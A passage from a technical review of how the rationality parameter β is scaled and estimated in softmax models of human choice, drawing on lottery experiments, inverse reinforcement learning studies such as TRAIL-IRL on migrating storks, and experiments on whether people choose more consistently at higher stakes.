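Here V is a lottery's value, and u_max and u_min are the utilities of the best and worst amounts that either lottery could pay. In the example, u_max − u_min is 10.35 for the first person and 1.10 for the second. With β = 10, the rule predicts the safe choice 66% of the time for the first and 79% for the second, which is the right order. Wilcox took the idea partly from hearing experiments, in which listeners confused the same target tones more often when the full set of tones covered a wider range.

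Utilities, like rewards, can undergo an affine transformation without changing the best choice, and the transformation doesn't affect contextual utility's predictions. Contextual utility divides by the range of outcomes, whereas Šošić and colleagues divide by the range of the options' own values. When two lotteries are almost equally good but their possible payoffs lie far apart, contextual utility predicts that each will be chosen about half the time. It therefore still distinguishes near-equal options from clearly unequal ones, and its predictions don't jump when two such lotteries tie.

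Contextual utility loses some information about stakes. If utility is a power of money, multiplying every payoff by five leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because the factor cancels. Wilcox infers that raising the payoffs in an experiment may be a weak way to encourage careful choices, and that narrowing the range of outcomes may work better.

An extreme outcome can also weaken a preference, as the disastrous action did. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings compares three lotteries. C averages 162 and pays between 0 and 200, D averages 160 and pays between 100 and 300, and E averages 150 and pays between 100 and 400. The scaled difference between C and E is 12/400 = 0.030, compared with 10/300 = 0.033 between D and E. The person therefore picks D over E more reliably than C over E, even though C is the best of the three.

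Wilcox's evidence isolates the effect of the rescaling better than the robot test does, because Wilcox held the theory of preferences fixed and changed only the model of errors. The data come from an experiment by Hey and Orme in which 80 people chose between lotteries that paid £0, £10, £20 or £30. Wilcox fitted each model to choices between lotteries whose worst payoff was £0, then used it to predict choices between lotteries that paid £10, £20 or £30. The test was demanding because people chose the safer lottery 76% of the time in the first set and 38% in the second.

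Contextual utility predicted choices significantly better than the ordinary softmax rule and two other error models. When Wilcox used a theory in which people can distort probabilities, replacing the ordinary rule with contextual utility improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by 113. Under contextual utility, adding those distortions to expected utility improved the log-likelihood by only 21. On the data used for fitting, contextual utility's advantage over the ordinary rule was not convincingly significant.

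Later experiments had similar results. Wilcox (2015) found that contextual utility and two other models whose errors depend on the options all predicted new choices better than the ordinary rule. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, analysed the lottery choices of 84 Greek students. The model that best fit the data and best predicted other data combined contextual utility with a mixture of two theories of preference. Their estimates of risk attitudes also changed drastically with the assumed model of errors.

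These results support dividing by a range that depends on the options, but they do not directly support the rule of Šošić and colleagues, which uses a different range.

### A fixed error rate

A simpler way to ignore the size of the reward is to assume that the expert takes the best action with a fixed probability, say 90%, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The expert's assumed competence is then the same however many actions there are. But the model treats a slight detour and a fatal mistake as equally likely, and its predicted probabilities change abruptly when one action overtakes another as the best. Pitis also notes that rules of this kind violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

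The table below gives the odds of choosing the best action over the second best under three rules. The parameters are set so that the odds are 9 to 1 when these actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9.

| Rule | Values 1.0 and 0.9 | Values 2.0 and 1.8 | Values 1.0, 0.9 and 0 | Values 1.0 and 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, β = 21.97 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| Normalised softmax, β = log 9 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
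| Fixed error rate of 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Adding a third action worth 0 has opposite effects in the last two rows. Under the normalised rule, it widens the range of values, which brings the rescaled values of the top two actions closer together. Under a fixed error rate, the third action receives half of the 10% that previously went to the second-best action.

Some economists combine a fixed error rate with a rule that depends on values. In one analysis, Wilcox adds a small probability that a person's attention lapses, in which case the person is equally likely to choose either lottery. In this model, lapses are the only source of error when one lottery is better in every respect, because people make fewer mistakes in such choices than value differences alone would predict.

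With only two options, the normalised rule and a fixed error rate are the same model. Research on pairwise choices can therefore test the normalised rule, though it was not designed to. *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) compared a fixed error rate with random noise added to the difference in value, which works much like the ordinary softmax rule. It combined each error model with nine theories of preference and fitted every combination separately to each of the 80 people in Hey and Orme's data.

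Models with a fixed error rate generally fitted better than noise models after a correction for the number of parameters, but people differed widely. For two of the first four people in one session, all nine fixed-rate models fitted better than all nine noise models. Eight of the nine best models were fixed-rate models for the third person and noise models for the fourth. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for one account of errors that suits everyone would be seriously misleading. Their search method could not guarantee finding the best fit for the fixed-rate models, so the comparison may understate how well those models fit.

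## Fixing the reward's size and estimating consistency

An observer can also keep the ordinary softmax rule, give all candidate rewards the same size, and estimate β from the data. The size can be set by convention because demonstrations determine only the product of β and the reward. *TRAIL-IRL* does this for groups of experts who may differ in what they want and how consistently they pursue it. It uses the maximum-entropy version of the softmax rule, with a temperature λ equal to 1/β.

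### Centring and a unit norm

Suppose the observer knows exactly how often an expert takes each action in each of N states. Many rewards fit this behaviour, and choosing one means choosing N + 1 numbers. These are the temperature and, for each state, a potential that shaping can add without changing the behaviour. *TRAIL-IRL* fixes all N + 1 with two conditions on the reward.

The first condition, centring, requires the rewards of the actions in each state to average zero. Shaping changes these averages, and only one choice of potentials brings them all to zero. To find it, imagine an agent that picks every action with equal probability, and let h(s) be the discounted reward it can expect from state s onwards. The centred reward of an action is

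R_c(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E averages over the possible next states s′. This is the advantage of taking action a once, compared with acting at random from the start, if all later actions are random too.

In the five-cell corridor with a goal reward of 1, the random agent's expected discounted returns from cells 1 to 5 are 0.95, 1.16, 1.62, 2.45 and 3.82. A step right from cell 3 therefore has a centred reward of 0.9 × 2.45 − 1.62 = 0.58, and a step left has −0.58. The centred rewards for stepping right from cells 1 to 5 are 0.09, 0.30, 0.58, 0.99 and 0.62.

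The second condition fixes the reward's norm, a measure of its overall size. With equal weights, the norm is the square root of the average squared reward over all state-action pairs. For a goal reward of C, the corridor's centred reward has a norm of 0.60C. Dividing the reward by its norm makes the norm 1, and multiplying β by the original norm keeps the behaviour unchanged. An expert with C = 1 and β = 1 then has a rescaled β of 0.60, as does one with C = 10 and β = 0.1. An expert with C = 1 and β = 3 has a rescaled β of 1.80.

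Together the two conditions determine both β and the reward. If the centred reward has a norm of 1, the norm of its product with β is β, and dividing the product by β gives the reward. The only exception is an expert who chooses uniformly at random in every state, because the centred reward is then zero everywhere and cannot be rescaled to a norm of 1.

Centring makes the reward unique, but it doesn't recover the expert's original reward. In the corridor, the original reward was 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, while the centred one rewards every step to the right. Both produce the same behaviour there, but they could lead to different routes if somebody added a door.

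### Sorting tracks by goal and by consistency

*TRAIL-IRL* assumes that there are K possible rewards and H possible temperatures, and that each track comes from one reward paired with one temperature. Two shoppers might head for the same shop, one directly and the other with detours, while a third walks directly to a different shop. The tracks are not labelled to show which ones share a reward or a temperature.

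It finds the groups by alternating between two tasks. First, it uses its current estimates to calculate the probability that each track came from each pair of reward and temperature. Then it holds those probabilities fixed and updates the estimates in turn:

1. The new frequency of each pair is its average probability across the tracks.
2. Each reward moves a small step in the direction that best improves the fit, and the method rescales it to a norm of 1.
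3. With the new rewards in place, the method tries a range of values for each temperature and keeps the best.

The method rejects any update that worsens the fit and repeats the cycle until the estimates settle. Because this can end at a solution that is only locally best, it starts from many points. It chooses K and H by comparing the fitted models on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters.

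The simulations used an 8-by-10 grid on which experts could move in eight directions or stay put. The experts headed for one of two opposite corners, at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 (β = 2 or 0.67). The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times with new random data. With 300 tracks of 1,000 steps each, the estimated temperatures averaged 0.501 and 1.496.

Short tracks were much harder to sort. An index of agreement with the true groups, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for chance, was 0.97 with 1,000 steps per track and 0.34 with ten. Raising the number of ten-step tracks from 50 to 300 barely helped, because each track still contained only ten choices. Closely spaced temperatures were also hard to separate. With four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, the index was only 0.46 even for tracks of 1,000 steps.

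The main comparison was with a model that had four separate rewards but a single shared temperature. On data from two rewards and two temperatures, this model scored 0.50 on the sorting index, compared with 0.97 for the full model. A method that sorted the tracks perfectly by goal and ignored consistency would also score about 0.50. The full model also predicted new tracks better, by about 0.002 in log-likelihood per action, which over 1,000 actions makes a typical track about nine times more probable.

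This result depends on the unit norm, which forced the shared-temperature model to give all four of its rewards the same size. Without that restriction it could have matched the full model exactly, because a reward R at a temperature of 0.5 predicts the same behaviour as 3R at a temperature of 1.5. The simulations therefore show that a model with equal-sized rewards needs more than one temperature when experts differ in consistency, but they can't show whether real experts differ in consistency or in how much they care.

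The full model does have the advantage of needing fewer free parameters. With four features in the reward, it needs 11 for two rewards and two temperatures, while a model with four rewards of unrestricted size needs 19, even with the temperature fixed at 1.

### Migrating storks

*TRAIL-IRL* also analyses 140 autumn tracks from 79 white storks tagged in south-west Germany. Each track gives one bird's daily position between August and October of one year. The researchers divided the map into cells 20 km wide and classified each day's movement as one of eight directions or a stay. The reward depended on five features: the bird's expected position the next day (two coordinates and their squares) and whether it stayed put.

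The BIC selected a model with four rewards and three temperatures of 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05 (β values of 1.84, 1.25 and 0.95). A model with three rewards and three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse, so the number of rewards is uncertain. The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse, but as in the simulations, the single-temperature models could not vary the size of their rewards.

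Two of the four rewards favoured flying south-west, one more directly than the other. A third favoured staying in the north, and the fourth favoured a long journey south, on average to about 18° N. Each additional year of age raised a bird's probability of belonging to the northern group by about 11 percentage points.

Birds with a higher temperature moved in less consistent directions and tended to be further ahead along the migration route than other birds with the same reward on the same date. This is a reason not to treat β as a measure of skill. *TRAIL-IRL* suggests that birds in front may fly less regularly because they are searching for rising air, which the birds behind can find by watching them. It cites Flack and colleagues, who found in 2018 that storks near the front of a flock of 27 circled less regularly in rising air. If that explanation is right, some of the birds with the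 lowest β were doing the hardest part of the navigation.

The stork tracks average 74 daily moves, which is short for this method. Tracks provably determine the rewards and temperatures if each has at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of states. That is 639 steps for the simulated grid with two rewards and two temperatures, and 189,431 for the stork model, which has 7,893 cells. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter tracks may be enough. But in the simulations with two rewards and two temperatures, the sorting index was only about 0.5 for tracks of 50 to 100 steps.

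Temperatures also differed between the groups. Of the 23 tracks assigned to the direct south-westward reward, 17 had the lowest temperature, while all six tracks assigned to the long-distance reward had the highest. The long-distance birds may have been less consistent, or fixing the norm at 1 may give their reward a different practical importance.

### Fixing β and leaving the reward free

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses a broader version of centring without the unit norm. It fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy that the analyst chooses. If this policy always takes the same action, the condition fixes that action's reward, which economists often set to zero for an "outside option" such as buying nothing. The condition removes the ambiguity from shaping but not the ambiguity of scale, so the paper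 also fixes β at 1, as PRISM does.

Two experts in the corridor can have the same goal reward of 1 but differ in consistency, with β = 1 for one and β = 3 for the other. Fixing β at 1 gives estimated goal rewards of 1 and 3, so the experts appear to differ in how much they want the goal. If the reward is instead scaled to unit norm, the estimated β values are 0.60 and 1.80, and the experts appear to differ in consistency.

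Fixing β is convenient for comparing policies for one expert. The paper shows that an analyst can use the logarithm of each action's observed probability as the reward. This gives the same differences in value between policies as the expert's true reward, measured in units of the expert's own temperature, so the analyst can tell which of two policies serves the expert better without any further convention. Gains for different people are not directly comparable in these units, because temperature can vary between people. A gain of 2 in these units equals 2 in the original reward units for an expert with β = 1, but only 0.67 for one with β = 3.

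### Estimating β together with the reward

Earlier researchers let β vary because the results depended too much on the value they assumed. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a prior for β to Ramachandran and Amir's model. They also let the data influence the prior on the reward, and searched for the most probable combination of reward and β.

The tests used a grid of 24 by 24 cells and 240 demonstrations of 48 steps. Some of the simulated experts chose at random among actions whose values were within ε of the best. With β fixed at 1, the inferred policy was most accurate at a moderate ε, where the expert's carelessness happened to suit that value, and less accurate for more careful or more careless experts. Larger rewards could in principle have made up for a β that was too low, but the prior favoured small ones. The method that estimated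 β did best at every ε. It also did better with flawless experts, for whom it estimated a β well above 1. Because it also had a more flexible prior on the reward, these tests do not isolate the benefit of estimating β.

Other simulated experts planned only a few steps ahead. Estimating β again worked better than fixing it, but no method found a policy better than the expert's. Choi and Kim attribute this to the assumption that consistency is constant, because these experts acted optimally up to their planning horizon and at random beyond it.

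Choi and Kim's method does not fix the reward's size, so the priors determine how the product of β and the reward is split between the two. Suppose there is one feature and the demonstrations show that β times its weight is 10. Choi and Kim's priors would give estimates of about 2.4 for β and 4.1 for the weight. If their prior for β had a mean of 0.5 instead of 1, the estimates would be about 1.4 and 7.2. The predicted behaviour is the same in both cases.

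In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) wanted a robot to learn a person's skill as well as their preferences, so that it could offer more help to beginners. In their simulations, a person steers a robot across a map with zones to avoid, slow zones and preferred roads. The researchers fixed the reward's size by scaling its five weights to add up to 1. The robot starts with a list of possible weights and six possible values of β between 0.1 and 100, and updates the probability of each combination after every trip.

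The simulations covered 300 cases with 20 trips each. When the robot assumed a wrong skill level, the loss from using its inferred preferences was about 100 times as large as when it estimated skill and preferences together. Assuming wrong preferences similarly made its estimates of skill inaccurate, and doubling the number of trips to 40 did not help. With joint estimation, the robot could soon tell experts from beginners, but after 20 trips it still could not distinguish β = 0.1 from β = 0.2, since both produce almost random movement.

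The factor of 100 overstates the practical benefit, because the researchers deliberately chose the wrong skill level from a different group, such as novice instead of expert, while the joint method's list always contained the true answer. When they removed the true answer from the list, the joint method's loss rose about sixfold and its error in β tripled. In that case, a version that searches a continuous range of weights and skill levels had a smaller loss than the list-based version. But the continuous version doesn't require the weights to add up to exactly 1, so its estimate of β depends partly on the prior, as Choi and Kim's does.

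IRLEED, which Beliaev and Pedarsani published in 2025, estimates β separately for each demonstrator. According to *TRAIL-IRL*, it assumes a shared reward plus an individual bias in each demonstrator's reward, and it requires knowing who produced each track. If the reward were purely shared, an observer could determine how many times more consistent one person is than another without knowing the reward's size. Individual biases complicate this because, if a bias simply adds to the shared reward R, a person with a bias of 0.5R and β = 1 behaves exactly like an unbiased person with β = 1.5.

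### A separate β for each feature

People may focus on one part of a task and neglect another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or found it hard to control while keeping the cup upright.

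Their model gives each feature its own β. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is the total amount of feature i along the trajectory and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations provide almost no information about θᵢ, and they look the same as those of an expert who is indifferent to the feature.

The conventions described so far cannot identify a separate β for each feature. With k features and one β, there are k + 1 unknowns and the demonstrations determine k products, so one condition on the reward's size is enough. With a separate β for each feature, the demonstrations still determine only k products, but there are 2k unknowns. If the coffee task had three features, for example, a unit norm would remove one of three ambiguities.

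Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot tell the person which features it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and request new demonstrations that take them into account. To find these features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour that either pursues or ignores the feature. It also uses a language model to judge which features are likely to matter, so that it does not ask about irrelevant ones. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random requests or by passively collecting more demonstrations. The new demonstrations help because they change the person's attention while the preferences presumably stay the same.

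### When two values of β can be compared

If two experts share a reward and an environment, the one with the higher β is more consistent. Changing the norm does not affect this ranking, because it multiplies both β values by the same number. If the experts have different rewards, the ranking can depend on the norm.

Suppose two cyclists choose between routes that differ in shade and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. The log-odds of taking one route over another are β times the difference in reward, which is a weighted sum of the differences in shade and quiet. The cyclists' choices determine only the product of β and each weight. These products are 3 for shade and 3 for quiet for the first cyclist, and 5 and 0 for the second. Two common conventions for the size of the weights give opposite rankings of the cyclists by β.

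| Convention for the weights | β of the first cyclist | β of the second cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to 1 | 4.24 | 5 |
| Absolute values add up to 1 | 6 | 5 |

*TRAIL-IRL* uses the first convention, after rescaling the features, and Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use the second for their list of possible weights. Neither convention is wrong, because the routes determine which cyclist chooses more reliably. If two routes are equally quiet, but one is fully shaded and the other has no shade, the first cyclist picks the better route 95.3% of the time and the second picks it 99.3% of the time. If one route is fully shaded and fully quiet and the other is neither, the figures are 99.8% for the first cyclist and 99.3% for the second.

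A third cyclist, with products of 2 and 2, has the same preferences as the first but is less consistent. This cyclist's β is 2.83 under the first convention and 4 under the second. Under both conventions, the first cyclist's β is 1.5 times as high.

Changing the scale of a feature can also reverse a ranking. If the observer scored quiet from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, the first cyclist's product for quiet would double to 6. β would then be 6.71 for the first cyclist and still 5 for the second, under the convention that the squares add up to 1. *TRAIL-IRL* avoids this dependence on units by rescaling the features according to how much they vary over the whole environment, but this makes β depend on the map.

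Suppose the observer's map of the corridor also includes a separate, empty corridor of five cells that the expert can't reach. The centred rewards there are all zero, so the average squared reward halves and the norm of the goal reward falls from 0.60 to 0.42. An expert who had a β of 0.60 now has one of 0.42, even though their behaviour is the same. The same concern applies to the stork map. The birds' observed paths ran through only 1,527 of its 7,893 cells, and the researchers added the rest as a margin or to fill gaps. All the cells count equally in the norm, so a wider margin could have changed the estimated temperatures. It could also have changed how birds with different rewards ranked in consistency, though not how birds with the same reward did.

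### Calibration with a known reward

Information from outside the demonstrations can set the reward's size in meaningful units, replacing an arbitrary convention. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons, one of which pays €2 more than the other, and presses the better one 90% of the time. The log-odds are 2.197, so β is 1.1 per euro. If the same person, with the same β, also steps right from cell 3 of the corridor 90% of the time, the value gap there must also be €2. The person therefore values each tick in the goal cell at about €1.30.

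Ghosal and colleagues tested this approach in grid worlds with coloured cells. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and found the β that best explained them. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five further responses. When the simulated people followed the softmax rule, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β. When the responses were also very noisy, it worked much better than assuming β = 1.

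They also tried simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people, and the fitted value changed little from one reward to another. It did not help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes, and for them the fitted β varied much more between rewards. A β measured on one reward may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under another, even in the same grid.

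Calibration can also help determine which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β for demonstrations, for comparisons between two trajectories, and for decisions about when to stop the robot. In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and less informative when it was high. A robot that is programmed with β = 1 for every kind of feedback may request demonstrations from someone who can barely operate the controls but could easily say which of two paths is better.

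In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult by making the controls slippery. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the inference on the fifth. The fitted values improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small and tested only whether β carried over between rewards in the same kind of grid, not between different tasks.

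Calibration assumes that people adopt the reward the experimenter describes. If a participant told to collect points also wants to finish quickly, every shortcut will be counted as a mistake and β will be underestimated. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to ensure people adopt the described reward outside a laboratory. They suggest that one could instead fit β while averaging over possible rewards, but then the scale would again depend on the prior over rewards.

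## Do people choose more consistently when more is at stake?

The normalised rule is an improvement only if people are no more careful when more is at stake. Many researchers would expect them to be more careful. Attention takes effort, so people might sensibly save it for decisions that matter. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) describes it as an intuitive feature of the maximum-entropy model that choice becomes "more deterministic when the stakes are high". But the paper's experiments compared ways of recovering rewards from demonstrations and did not test whether people behave this way.

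### Wider gaps and larger payoffs

The softmax rule makes two predictions about stakes. Within one setting, people should make fewer errors when the options differ more in payoff. And if an experimenter multiplies every payoff by the same number, the log-odds of a correct choice should be multiplied by that number too. The second prediction is much stronger. Someone who picks the better of two options 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. With payoffs five times as large, the odds should rise to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, which means picking the better option 99.6% of the time.

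The table compares the predictions of four rules for choices between two options, assuming that the value of money is proportional to the amount.

| Rule | Wider gap in the same setting | All payoffs five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Fewer errors | Log-odds five times as large |
| Contextual utility | Fewer errors, if the range of outcomes stays the same | No change |
| Normalised softmax | No change | No change |
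| Fixed error rate | No change | No change |

Five times the money may not be worth five times as much to the person choosing. If value grows with the square root of the amount, multiplying payoffs by five widens the value gaps by a factor of only 2.24. A weak effect of payoffs on consistency could therefore mean that β falls as the stakes rise, or that β is constant and each extra euro matters less. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it also measures how people value money, for instance through their attitudes to risk.

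### Games with multiplied payoffs

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, 2000) tested the second prediction in two-player games with two actions per player. It tested logit quantal response equilibrium, a model in which each player chooses by the softmax rule and correctly anticipates how often the other will take each action.

A made-up game shows why scaling up the payoffs is a useful test. Ann and Bob each choose left or right. Ann receives 9 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right and nothing otherwise. Bob receives 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, Ann chooses left 50% of the time and Bob 10%. Multiplying all the payoffs by four doesn't change these percentages. If both are softmax players with β = 1, however, it lowers Ann's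 from 89% to 74% and Bob's from 31% to 13%. An experimenter can therefore look for a shift that standard game theory does not predict.

McKelvey and colleagues found little support for the predicted effects of payoff size. Their model fitted the data significantly better when it allowed for differences between players. These results are evidence against a single fixed β, but not clear evidence for rescaling, because the predictions also assume that players anticipate each other correctly, and the players may have been bad at that.

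### Lotteries at two payoff levels

Choices between lotteries involve no opponent, and they reveal attitudes to risk. Drichoutis and Lusk had 84 students choose between the same ten pairs of lotteries at two payoff levels, one five times the other. At the lower level, the safer lottery paid €2 or €1.60 and the riskier one paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher amount in each lottery rose from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last.

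This design nearly isolates the effect of scale. At each payoff level, the first nine pairs have the same four possible payoffs, so contextual utility divides by the same range for all of them. (The tenth pair was a comprehension check, and the analysis excluded the 16 students who failed it.) Within one level, dividing by the range is therefore equivalent to choosing a different β. Almost the only difference between contextual utility and the ordinary softmax rule is how they treat the fivefold increase in payoffs.

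Drichoutis and Lusk assumed that utility is proportional to money raised to the power 1−r, where r is the coefficient of risk aversion. Multiplying payoffs by five then multiplies the utility gaps by 5^(1−r). Fitting the ordinary softmax rule with expected utility gave an estimate of r = 0.68, so this model predicts that the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.7, whereas contextual utility predicts no growth.

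Switching from the ordinary rule to contextual utility improved the log-likelihood from −738.1 to −719.2 without adding any parameters. Predictions for students left out of the fitting improved by nearly as much. The estimate of risk aversion, r, also fell to 0.60. The ordinary rule may have exaggerated risk aversion because a higher r weakens the predicted effect of larger payoffs.

These results favour full rescaling, at least for prizes of up to about €19, but they depend on the assumption that all the students share one value of r and one of β. The ratio rule, which also ignores scale here, fitted worse than the ordinary softmax rule under expected utility but better under a theory in which people can distort probabilities.

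Wilcox found a related pattern when comparing people. Standard utility formulas can give smaller utility gaps to more risk-averse people, as in the earlier example of the sure £100. Wilcox fitted the ordinary rule separately to 53 people who had each made 500 lottery choices. The estimated β rose about 69-fold for each increase of 1 in r, which roughly offset the smaller gaps. An analyst who gave everyone the same β would wrongly expect the most risk-averse people to choose almost at random.

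Contextual utility predicted the choices of Hey and Orme's 80 participants well, as described earlier, but this is less direct evidence about stakes because the experiment changed which amounts the lotteries could pay without multiplying all of them by the same number. Ignoring the scale of payoffs is also not enough to make a rule describe people well. The ratio rule ignores scale, yet it fitted the same data much worse than the ordinary softmax rule, with a log-likelihood of −5,449 compared with −5,311 under expected utility.

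### Learning about small and large rewards

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, varied the stakes tenfold. Sixty people learned by trial and error about pairs of symbols, in which one symbol gave the better outcome 75% of the time and the other 25%. Depending on the pair, people could win €1 or nothing, win €0.10 or nothing, lose €1 or nothing, or lose €0.10 or nothing.

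People chose the better symbol about equally often whether they were winning money or avoiding losses. The softmax rule predicts this once people know the values, because subtracting €1 from every outcome turns a chance of winning €1 into a chance of losing €1. People chose the better symbol modestly more often when €1 was at stake than when €0.10 was.

A learning model with a fixed β and rewards in euros predicted a larger improvement than the researchers observed. A model that rescaled the outcomes, so that the better one in each pair counted as 1 and the worse as 0, predicted too small an improvement. The best model overall used a weighted average, with weight ω on the rescaled outcome and 1 − ω on the amount in euros.

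Suppose ω is 0.5 and someone has learned to pick the better €0.10 symbol 70% of the time. The weighted model predicts that the same person will pick the better €1 symbol 82% of the time. The prediction would be 99.98% with a fixed β and no rescaling, and 70% with full rescaling.

The result therefore favours something between a fixed β and full rescaling, but the modest improvement may also be because people care less than ten times as much about €1 as about €0.10. A model with a fixed β and a reduced value for €1 fitted the learning trials as well as the weighted average did. Their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, averaged 180.2 and 180.5 per person, respectively.

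The weighted model did better in a later test, where people chose between symbols from different pairs. They picked the better €0.10 symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of its comparisons, but picked the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that people preferred the symbol that was worth less.

Bavard and colleagues also tested a model that rescales values at the moment of choice, which is closer to the rule of Šošić and colleagues. It had the worst overall fit of the five models they compared. This is weak evidence against the normalised rule, because the model divided the value gap by the sum of the two values instead of their range, and its formula, as printed, makes the larger loss more likely to be chosen when both values are negative.

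A weighted average also makes the predictions depend on the units of reward again. With rewards in cents, the part that isn't rescaled would be 100 times as large. In the example above, ω would have to be 0.99 instead of 0.5 to give the same predictions, with β adjusted to match. An observer who does not know the size of an expert's reward therefore cannot directly use a value of ω from an experiment.

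### Goals and habits

One later explanation of these results comes from Molinaro and Collins (2023), who argue in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* that people's own goals affect how much they value an outcome. Someone who is trying to find the better symbol might be almost as pleased to succeed for €0.10 as for €1. In that case β could be constant, and the mistake would be to treat the payment as the whole reward.

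Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, suggest that people tend to repeat what they have done before in the same context. Suppose one pair of symbols pays out 70% and 20% of the time, and another pays out 70% and 50% of the time. People often come to prefer the 70% symbol from the first pair, although both 70% symbols are worth the same. The difference in payout is easier to notice in the first pair, so people may choose its 70% symbol more often while learning. Wagner and colleagues argue that this repetition helps to create the preference.

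They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier data sets, including both of the 2018 experiments and two from the later work of Bavard and colleagues. A model that combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat actions outperformed a model based on internal goals and every rescaling model they tested. This weakens the evidence for rescaling, especially evidence from choices between symbols that people had learned about separately.

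Habits could also hide part of the effect of stakes. Suppose value alone would give log-odds of 0.2 in a low-stakes choice and 2 in a high-stakes one. A habit that adds 1 to both makes them 1.2 and 3, so the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. Habits are a problem for Bayesian IRL too, because an expert who follows a familiar route out of habit will look more consistent than if they chose by value alone.

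Other evidence fits some kind of rescaling, but not the exact form of the normalised rule. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos found that people valued the two better options in a set of three less when the worst option was worth more. Under the normalised rule, raising the worst option's value would lower the middle option's score but leave the best option's score at 1.

Larger rewards may also affect speed more than accuracy. In *A Mouse-Tracking Paradigm for Value-Driven Attentional Capture* (2026), 45 people learned to associate the colours of targets with high or low rewards. They responded correctly to 95% of high-value targets and 94% of low-value ones. In a replication with 59 people, accuracy was 92% and 91%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups responded faster to high-value targets, by 18 and 13 milliseconds respectively. The task tested attention rather than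 choice between rewards, but it shows that a model based only on which response people make can miss part of the effect of incentives.

### From short experiments to long tasks

It is hard to know how far these findings apply to a surgeon or a driver. Most of the experiments involved two options and small sums. In the learning experiments, people also made mistakes because they did not yet know which option was better, whereas IRL usually assumes that the expert knows the task. A large difference in value between the options is easier to discover by trial and error, so it can reduce errors during learning even if it does not make people more careful afterwards.

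Experience may increase rescaling. Bavard and colleagues found that it developed gradually and was stronger when people had more information about outcomes. In their first experiment, 20 people saw only the results of their own choices, and a model without rescaling fitted the learning trials better than one with full rescaling. In the second, 40 people also saw the other symbol's payoff for half of the pairs, and the model with full rescaling fitted better. An expert who knows all the alternatives well might therefore be closer to the normalised rule, but the experiments were far too short to test the effects of years of practice.

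It is also unclear whether people in a long task respond to the importance of the whole task or of each step. A wrong step from cell 3 of the corridor loses 1.54 out of a possible 8.1. Someone who concentrates because the whole task matters may be careful even when a wrong step would lose very little. The softmax rule instead makes reliability depend on the value gap at each step.

The difference matters because Skalse and Abate's reassuring result about a wrong β holds only if consistency is the same in every state of a task.

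Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state its own β(s), so consistency can vary between states. With one expert, carelessness in a state is hard to distinguish from indifference, as it was with a separate β for each feature. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward but make mistakes in different states. This may not help if everyone struggles on the same slippery stretch of road. Unless the model restricts β(s) or the reward, halving everyone's β there changes the predictions in the same way as halving the reward there.

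Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but did not run the experiment. The paper reports only a small check on simulated behaviour, so it provides no evidence about how much people's consistency varies between states.

### Showing and doing

Demonstrators may also have a purpose that the softmax model leaves out. In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the correct goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, people who were showing approached from the side that best distinguished that goal from the others an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. People who were showing also swerved more often on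 the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted.

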